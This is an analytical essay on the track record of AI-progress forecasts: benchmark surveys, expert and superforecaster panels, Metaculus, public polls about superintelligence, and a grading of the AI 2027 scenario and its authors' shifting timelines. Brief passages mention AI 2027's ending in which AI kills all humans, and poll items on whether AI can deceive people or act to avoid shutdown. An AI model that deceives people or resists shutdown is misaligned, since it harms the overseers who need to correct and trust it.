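| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

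The median forecast was very close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Epoch originally reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%, which made the forecast look more accurate than it was, and later corrected the figure. Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

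The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this overstates the forecasters' accuracy because errors in opposite directions offset each other. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it.

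The respondents also judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. They could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and on the five benchmarks between 70% and 87% of those ranges did. They did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

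### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the closest thing to a continuous record of expert opinion. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, who earned their forecasting records in geopolitical tournaments. Members of the public also answer the panel's questions.

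Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's median dates for it are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the same assumption, the middle half of the median expert's forecast runs from 2039 to 2065. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI specialists did. On the 2026 panel, they expect AGI three years earlier than the experts do, even though the panel sets a demanding standard for AGI. The people and questions differ, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much superforecasters' views have changed, but they no longer stand out as the sceptical group.

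The panel also repeats questions to the same people, which surveys with fresh samples can't do. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how large they expected AI's impact to be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among those who answered both times, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most people's answers barely changed.

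Some of the panel's near-term forecasts already look too low. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median would be right only if the record rose by no more than about another 10% by the end of the year.

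The panel's forecasts were further off on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published those forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and pointed to the 2022 tournament as further evidence.

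That judgement is probably right about benchmarks, but the programming result is weak evidence for it. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four leading models before it had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. One or two lucky solutions make a big difference on such a small test. The time-horizon forecast supports the same conclusion and doesn't rely on that test.

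The panel's most direct question about rapid progress described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked respondents to predict what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as the chance experts gave it. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), pointed out the mistake, and comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised its report after the criticism. The figure is not the experts' probability of rapid progress, because a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario, would also answer 23%. The forecasts in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) don't provide that probability either, because they estimate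 what would follow if progress were slow or rapid.

### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and see the combined result, has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive, one with fairly lenient criteria and one with stricter ones. According to Hadshar, the median forecasts on 31 October 2022, when the tournament closed, were 2028 for the lenient question and 2040 for the strict one. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed August 2028 and October 2032, respectively.

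The strict date has moved about eight years earlier, so the expected wait has fallen from around 18 years to six. The lenient date has hardly changed in almost four years, as expected if the original forecast was about right. The criteria in the XPT question fall between the two, so in 2022 the superforecasters' date of 2060 was at least 20 years later than the date Metaculus users expected for a comparable system.

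Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people excited about AI may be more likely to choose questions about it. Some XPT participants accused the site of an optimistic bias about AI, for that reason or others. But forecasters with accurate records don't all predict late dates. Hadshar notes that Samotsvety, a team of competitive forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 in January 2023, only months after the XPT superforecasters gave it 1%. Samotsvety defined AGI as passing a demanding Turing test, which explains some of the difference but hardly all of it.

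### From next year's benchmarks to superintelligence

These records would help in judging a forecast of superintelligence if people who are accurate about next year's benchmarks are also more likely to be right about later developments. There is some reason to think they are, because forecasting skill lasts and carries over between subjects. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

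Long-range forecasts also depend on short-range expectations, which can turn out wrong. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the superforecasters' expectations with the inputs to an Epoch model that estimates when AI will become transformative. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6.4–11% a year, while Epoch's range, based on past trends, was 34–91%. They also expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, when Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Replacing Epoch's figures with theirs moved the model's median date from 2036 to 2065, and spending growth made the biggest difference. A forecast that is late because it assumes slow spending growth should therefore move earlier if spending grows quickly.

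But the same exercise suggests that most of the superforecasters' doubt did not come from their estimates of the model's inputs. With those estimates, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The model estimates when AI will be able to perform a transformative task at human level, whereas the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. Someone can accept that AI will have the ability and still doubt that the economy will grow so fast. Better predictions about spending and algorithms would do little to settle that disagreement.

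People can also agree on future benchmark scores but disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ crucially on how much benchmark progress indicates progress towards AGI. RE-Bench tasks, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. Lifland and Erdil could predict the same RE-Bench score for next year, see it come true, and both keep their timelines, because the score would be equally likely under either view (a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule).

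Two studies found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and their long-range views. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about equally well on the benchmark questions (p = 0.39, so chance could easily explain the small difference). In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100.

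Neither result rules out a link. Since 90% of the AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI by 2040, the comparison was mostly between people with short timelines and people with slightly longer ones. The tournament's accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and the long-range beliefs were about danger rather than speed. On the AI questions alone, the domain experts did better than the superforecasters and also gave earlier dates. That fits the idea that accuracy carries over, but it compares only two groups on four closely related questions.

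The benchmark record is therefore mainly evidence about one part of a fast forecast, the claim that capability trends will continue. People who have repeatedly underestimated those trends have reason to move their dates earlier, but it is unclear by how much. The LEAP experts expected a programming score in 2030 that a model reached almost immediately, but subtracting five years from their AGI date for that reason would be a mistake. Someone who predicts benchmarks accurately may also still be wrong about whether AI will take over research or whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

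Revenue is harder for sceptics to dismiss. Epoch estimates that the three companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than even a group expecting HLMI within a few years had predicted. If benchmark scores greatly overstated AI's usefulness, sales should have lagged behind them. But customers can pay a great deal for help with programming and office work even if AI can't direct research.

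A better test would ask people about the points on which they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to do this with 22 participants. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

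AI forecasters may eventually let researchers measure how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead. Developers can limit a system to information from before a certain date and have it predict events whose outcomes are already known, which avoids waiting decades for the results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, such systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers still need to find out how much worse they do on other kinds. Even a good result over twenty years of past events would leave some doubt about forecasts of superintelligence, because no intelligence explosion occurred in those years.

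## Public opinion as evidence

People cite polls about AI as evidence of when superintelligence will arrive, to show what voters want governments to do about it, or to check a scenario that predicted how the public would react. A poll that is good evidence of what voters want may be very weak evidence of when superintelligence will arrive.

### What Americans expect

Pollsters have described the arrival of advanced AI in very different words. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey in which 2,000 Americans estimated the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 50 years. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 adults, surveyed by the Pew Research Center in August 2024, with those of 1,013 AI experts. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for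 a ban on superintelligence, sponsored a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, published the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and the institute summarized them in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults in October 2025, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports the survey's figures on AI's future. The polling firm Public First has asked about human-level AI in two consecutive years. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public, mostly unusually engaged survey participants, weighted to match the population.

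| Poll | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | Machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human | Median respondent: 54% chance by 2028 |
| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | AI will "think on its own" within 20 years | 40% extremely or very likely, 24% somewhat likely, 22% unlikely, 14% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | AI performs as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks | 49% expect it within two years |
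| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | AI significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 49% expect it within five years |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 2025 | AI can perform any intellectual task a human can | 64% somewhat or very likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 2025 | AI keeps improving but never surpasses human intelligence | 61% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First | AI reaches a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s | 55% expect it |
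| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | Median date 2037 |

The public members of the standing panel expect slower progress than the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects the eight-hour milestone in 2030 and the median superforecaster expects it in 2028. The public expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3 hours at the end of 2026, but it was already longer than that when the survey closed.

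In 2018 the American public expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than AI researchers did. GovAI combined survey answers using AI Impacts' method and found that Americans gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, while the researchers' date at the time was 2061. GovAI's definition was easier to meet than AI Impacts', but GovAI doubted that this explained the 35-year gap, partly because a pilot survey with another definition had also produced early dates.

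It is now 2026, and no machine does almost every job, including plumbing and nursing, better than a typical person. The public's forecast gave 2026 only a 50% chance, so this isn't much of a failure. The public's date may still prove closer than the researchers' date of 2061, as it will if such machines arrive before the middle of 2043. By December 2024, the researchers had moved their date to 2042.

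Pew's results show that the public expects more of AI than experts do on some questions and less on others. McClain and colleagues found that 48% of experts thought AI unlikely to think on its own within 20 years, compared with 22% of the public. But 74% of experts, and only 17% of the public, thought AI extremely or very likely to make people more productive. Experts were also almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. "Think on its own" has no agreed test, and a researcher who expects AI to outperform every professional may still deny that it thinks.

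The Future of Life Institute came closest to polling the public about an intelligence explosion. Before answering, respondents read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks". According to Bryson Gillette, few respondents thought superhuman AI would quickly follow expert-level AI. Anyone who quotes the poll's early dates to support a fast forecast should quote that answer too.

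### Expecting, wanting and reacting

Many polls about the speed of AI progress measure preferences, like the surveys that asked researchers whether they wanted a slowdown. YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, 22% think the pace is about right and 1% think it is too slow. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority find AI's development faster than they had expected, but their answers depend as much on their earlier expectations as on AI. The answers also concern progress up to March 2026, which is accepted both by forecasters who expect fast progress and by those who expect slow progress.

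Polls on prohibiting superintelligence measure what people want, and their results depend heavily on the options offered. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% said that superhuman AI should either wait until it is proven safe and controllable or never be developed, but only 30% chose "never". PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes an earlier AI Policy Institute poll of 1,118 voters, in which 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. That 63% may well include people who would accept superintelligence once it is safe. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) says that most of the 1,007 likely voters the institute surveyed in June 2026 preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban.

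Some campaigners make public support a condition for developing superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* quotes a statement that would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". A poll is the right evidence for whether that buy-in exists. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, cites one to show that it doesn't, and then quotes a warning that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. The poll supports only the claim about buy-in, but a reader could easily think it also supports the warning.

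People can also make the mistake of treating a belief's popularity as evidence that it is true when they argue against fast forecasts. A sceptic could quote the 61% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll who think AI will probably never surpass human intelligence, and conclude that ordinary people have seen through the hype. An enthusiast would make the same mistake by quoting the 64% in the same poll who think AI will probably be able to do any intellectual task.

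Forecasters can reasonably consider what the public wants if it changes what governments do. If the public demands a pause and gets one, superintelligence will arrive later. But poll responses put little pressure on a government if voters care more about other issues, and at the end of 2025 hardly any Americans named computers and technology as the country's most important problem.

Polls can also be used to check predictions about the public itself. Polling showed, for example, that the AI Digest's forecasters had overestimated public concern about AI. If a scenario predicted a public backlash in 2027 and one occurred, the scenario would deserve credit for its political forecast but very little for its forecast of superintelligence, because deepfakes and lost jobs could cause a backlash even if AI progress were slow.

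### When a crowd knows more than its members

Polls can be useful evidence even when most respondents aren't experts, because averaging many guesses can produce a better answer than almost any single guess. In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is reliable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter has the same chance of being right, and voters make their mistakes independently. If that chance is above 50%, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, and approaches certainty. With a 55% chance each, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time.

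The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. When each voter has a 45% chance of being right, only slightly worse than a coin toss, the majority of a 1,001-person group is wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

Independence matters just as much. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), the average of n opinions is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

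effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 respondents and a correlation (ρ) of 0.05 between them, the effective number of independent respondents is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20. Asking a million people would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 20. If each of 20 independent people has a 55% chance of being right, their majority is right only about 67% of the time.

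Nobody has measured this correlation for beliefs about superintelligence, but 0.05 seems low because Americans have watched the same films and read the same headlines about the same few companies. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll had also just read the same description of what AI researchers believe.

A poll's margin of error doesn't account for any of this. Bryson Gillette's margin of 2.2 percentage points indicates how closely the opinions of the 2,000 people polled probably match those of all American adults. A larger sample would reduce that margin, but it wouldn't correct any mistaken beliefs the public holds about AI.

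It is also unknown whether the public is better or worse than a coin toss about superintelligence, but its knowledge of existing AI gives some indication. Bryson Gillette asked which of 16 things AI could already do. Many people recognised that it can recommend films and translate, but just under half gave the right answer on whether it can deceive humans, and fewer still on whether it can act to avoid being shut down. Some of the others were unsure. Even so, the majority was least reliable on the more unusual abilities, and superintelligence is further from everyday experience than any of them. People disagree about ordinary abilities too. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), 33% rated AI better than humans at questions requiring complex reasoning and 28% rated it worse.

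Counting only knowledgeable respondents would help, but there is no agreed way to identify them. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 15% of those who scored well on the 16 questions thought something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 36% of those who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert.

### Answers made up on the spot

In the 1960s the American political scientist Philip Converse found evidence against Condorcet's assumption that voters have opinions. He examined surveys that had asked the same people the same questions every two years. On abstract policy issues, many people switched sides between interviews, apparently at random. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion and had made up an answer because they were asked. He called such answers non-attitudes.

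Surveys about superintelligence are likely to collect non-attitudes, answers from people who have no real opinion on the subject. Public First found that 44% of Americans didn't know that leading AI companies were trying to build it. Elon University's *Poll*, a survey of 1,005 adults in July 2025, let respondents say they didn't know how AI would affect various human abilities, and the public did so more often than experts. When a survey instead asks for a number, people who don't know often say 50%, and if enough of them say it about the next ten years, the survey will report that advanced AI is about ten years away. This may partly explain why GovAI's median respondent gave 54% for 2028 and the median in its 2017 pilot was 44% for 2027.

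Random answers to a poll don't always cancel out, because their distribution depends on the options offered. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll could say that superhuman AI already exists, will come in 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, 11–20 or more than 20 years, or will never come. Someone choosing among these seven options at random would pick five years or less 43% of the time, not far below the 49% that the poll reported. Guessing can't explain all the results, though, because random answers would put expert-level AI within two years only 29% of the time, and 49% of respondents expected it by then.

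Android Central reports that 63% of respondents in the Yahoo/YouGov poll thought AI would probably become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, while 61% thought it would probably never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must therefore have agreed with both statements. The simpler explanation is probably that people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, though a careful person could also agree with both, since two incompatible outcomes can each be "somewhat likely".

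Wording affects answers even about preferences that people presumably do hold. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of respondents in 2023 thought AI development was too fast, while 72% in an AI Policy Institute poll preferred slowing it down. When that question included more detail, the share preferring a slowdown was still 72%, but the share wanting to speed up rose from 8% to 15%. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated a YouGov poll, found slightly lower support, and suggested that its more neutral wording might be the reason. In 2026, 65% of respondents told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. This may reflect a real change since 2023, but the questions differ too much to tell.

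Expected dates vary widely between polls. Public First found that 55% of respondents expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. The Future of Life Institute found that almost as many expected expert-level AI by late 2027, about twelve years sooner, even though that sounds like a harder milestone.

### How far a poll should move a forecast

Repeating a question with the same wording avoids some of these problems. Long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, according to Our World in Data, but the available repeats show little change. Public First's figure for human-level AI was 56% one year and 55% the next. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, the public's average rating rose by only 0.07 points, much less than the experts' or the superforecasters'. If public expectations hardly respond to new developments in AI, they are weak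 evidence about future ones.

A poll should count for little as evidence. Suppose, generously, that the probability of a poll finding that a majority expects superhuman AI within five years is 55% if the fast forecast is right and 50% if the slow one is. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, so someone who gave the fast forecast a 20% chance before seeing such a poll should now give it about 21.6%.

If the poll instead finds no such majority, the probabilities are 45% and 50%, the ratio is 0.9, and the 20% falls to about 18.4%. The two changes are the same size because both follow from the same assumption about how much the public knows. Someone who would ignore a poll in which most people expect superintelligence soon should therefore also ignore one in which most people think it will never come.

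## Grading a detailed scenario: AI 2027

A scenario that gives dates and figures for the years before 2030 can be checked much sooner than a forecast that says only that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. The best-known such scenario is *AI 2027*, which five authors published on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, and that they tried to be concrete because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

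In the scenario, AI agents appear in mid-2025 as personal assistants that can order a burrito but struggle to find users, while specialised agents begin to change programming. A fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By the end of 2026, AI software research goes 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI, and the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. AI fully automates coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings, and in one AI kills all humans by mid-2030.

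### The pace method

In February 2026 the scenario's authors graded their predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

pace = time the scenario took to reach today's real value ÷ time that has really passed

Suppose the scenario has a benchmark score rising steadily from 40 to 80 in eight months, but the real score after eight months is 66. The scenario reached 66 after 5.2 months, so real progress is 5.2 ÷ 8 = 0.65 times as fast as the scenario's. If everything continues at that pace, an event that the scenario places 24 months after the start will take 24 ÷ 0.65, or about 37 months.

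This stretching assumes a constant pace, which anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research has particular reason to doubt. In this example, reality is 2.8 months behind the scenario after eight months, and those eight months look identical whether the pace then stays constant, rises to match the scenario's, or doubles. If a single delay caused the lag and progress matches the scenario's pace from then on, the event arrives after 26.8 months. If AI starts to help with research more than the scenario supposed, and the pace doubles to 1.3, the remaining 18.8 months of the story take only 14.5, and the event arrives after 22.5 months, earlier than in the scenario.

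The authors calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the 2027 takeoff would shift to the period from late 2027 to mid-2029. But they expected progress to slow as companies added computing power and staff more slowly, and adjusting for this moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. They also guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

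### Grades by metric

Overall, quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. Some of the individual results follow.

| Metric | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
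| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Path leading to automated coding in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Computing power | Continued rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

Revenue was slightly higher than AI 2027 predicted, but OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly. The two can differ from a forecast in opposite directions because revenue depends on what customers will pay for today's AI, whereas a valuation also reflects what investors expect later. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out and took about six months to reach $500 billion, compared with about two months in the scenario.

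The time-horizon grade depends on which prediction one uses. The authors originally shared a graph that contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times the pace predicted by that graph.

Uplift did badly for a different reason. The authors decided they had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. Uplift rose during the year, but their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their old estimate for the start of the scenario, so uplift had made almost no progress along the scenario's timeline.

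The blog Second Thoughts objected that uplift was only 17% of the predicted level by the authors' own estimate, and that the 65% figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. That answers the complaint that the grade leaves out real-world usefulness, but not the complaint about uplift. The scenario reaches superintelligence in 2027 only because AI speeds up research, so a large miss on uplift matters more than its weight in an average across categories.

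By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast, and at that pace full automation of coding would come in mid-2027. The improvement since February is hard to interpret because Lifland and colleagues had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. The dropped benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst misses. They named public attention to AI as their biggest error. They also saw little sign of the sweeping Chinese national effort that the scenario had placed in mid-2026.

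By November one quantity was ahead of schedule. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and they said this came five months earlier than in the scenario. This measure differs from uplift in software research because overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI speeds up much less. For example, if half of progress came from software and half from computing power, and AI sped up only the software half, software progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

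The five-month lead is much less certain than the revenue grade. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were from 1.3 to 3, and the lead would probably disappear at the bottom of that range. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence-explosion scenarios who complained that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". The lead also does not mean that everything in the scenario is happening five months early.

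### Gradings by other people

The authors chose the metrics, estimated uplift themselves and decided how to combine the results, so they had many opportunities to favor their own forecast, but they did not do so in February. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The authors instead averaged by category and got 58–66%, arguing that computing power is easier to predict than what AI can do with it. They also published their spreadsheet, so critics can combine the results differently.

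The earliest outside review was more favorable than the authors' own assessment. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* described progress as "roughly one month behind the scenario" and the mid-2025 predictions as substantially vindicated. But the scenario was only about five months old, so a one-month lag meant that progress had covered four months of the story in five. At that pace of 0.8, an event due in two years would arrive six months late. The mid-2025 predictions were also fairly easy to make, because they were published in April and looked only about four months ahead.

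Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) credited the scenario with foreseeing the uneven success of agents, which had improved enormously at coding and research but won few consumers. The scenario's authors reached the same verdict. Agreement on this point modestly supports the scenario, since someone who expected AI progress to level off in 2028 could have made the same prediction for 2025.

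Naam gave a much harsher assessment in November 2026, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the scenario with the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that were about nine minutes long. At OpenAI, it reached the same success rate on 16-minute tasks, after Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests. He concluded that the real research tasks AI can do are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario claims, and that the gap is growing.

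AI 2027's figures referred to software tasks like those in METR's benchmark, so Naam's comparison does not quite test its predictions. As Naam acknowledges, the authors knew that real work might be harder. METR also measures tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for that difference, a gap of more than tenfold remains to be explained. An AI that takes over research has to do real research tasks, so the gap is a serious problem for the scenario unless it closes quickly. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his figures don't directly contradict METR's finding there.

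Progress can be behind *AI 2027* and still be faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took between six and 18 months, which is 0.33 to 1 times the pace they promised.

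The scenario was also faster than most of its authors expected. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario had one in March 2027. Progress in line with his median would have been a little under 0.4 times as fast as the scenario. The measured pace of 0.65 was therefore slower than the scenario but faster than his median implied.

### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI over several years. The authors inferred some of the early dates from forecasts about related milestones.

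| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2020 | 2050, then 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

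Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 partly because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that also surprised the 2022 tournament's forecasters. He and Kokotajlo both moved to later dates during 2025, although AI progress was not unusually slow. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons were growing perhaps 50% faster than they had historically. Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was possible, including an eight-hour time horizon by August, but it didn't happen. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt's reasoning. Lifland also cited corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down.

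In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. Newspapers then exaggerated the change. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". The AI Futures Project pointed out that several newspapers had compared the new model's output with the old most likely year instead of the old median, and that some had presented a result based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since AI 2027 was published, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

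The dates moved earlier again in 2026, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) had the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, went from 2029 in February to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's August median was January 2030, with a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

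After METR's report in November, the authors changed their forecast to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median for that milestone had been around 2030.

### What the revisions show

A sound forecaster can reasonably change a forecast, but shouldn't be able to predict which way the next change will go. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 and expects a report next month. If the report is equally likely to raise the estimate to 60% or lower it to 20%, the average is 40% and the current estimate is consistent. If they are sure the report will raise it to 60%, their estimate should already be 60%.

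Median dates need slightly different treatment, because they tend to move later as long as the predicted event hasn't happened. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2036 has a median of the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without AGI, nine equally likely years remain and the median becomes mid-2032. The forecaster has made no mistake, because there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in 2027, in which case the forecaster would have had no later date to announce.

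Kokotajlo's forecasts for advanced AI have moved both earlier and later, contrary to the sceptics' frequent claim that the date always recedes. Between 2018 and 2022 his median moved earlier by 43 years. In 2025 it moved later by about three and a half years, far more than the passage of one year can explain. In 2026 his forecasts moved earlier three times.

The record suggests instead that the authors may respond to evidence too slowly. Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. If each of those 11 revisions had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of the direction changing no more than twice would have been about 5%. This is weak evidence, because some revisions were tiny and they don't all concern the same milestone. But predicting that each revision would go the same way as the one before would have been right eight times out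 of ten.

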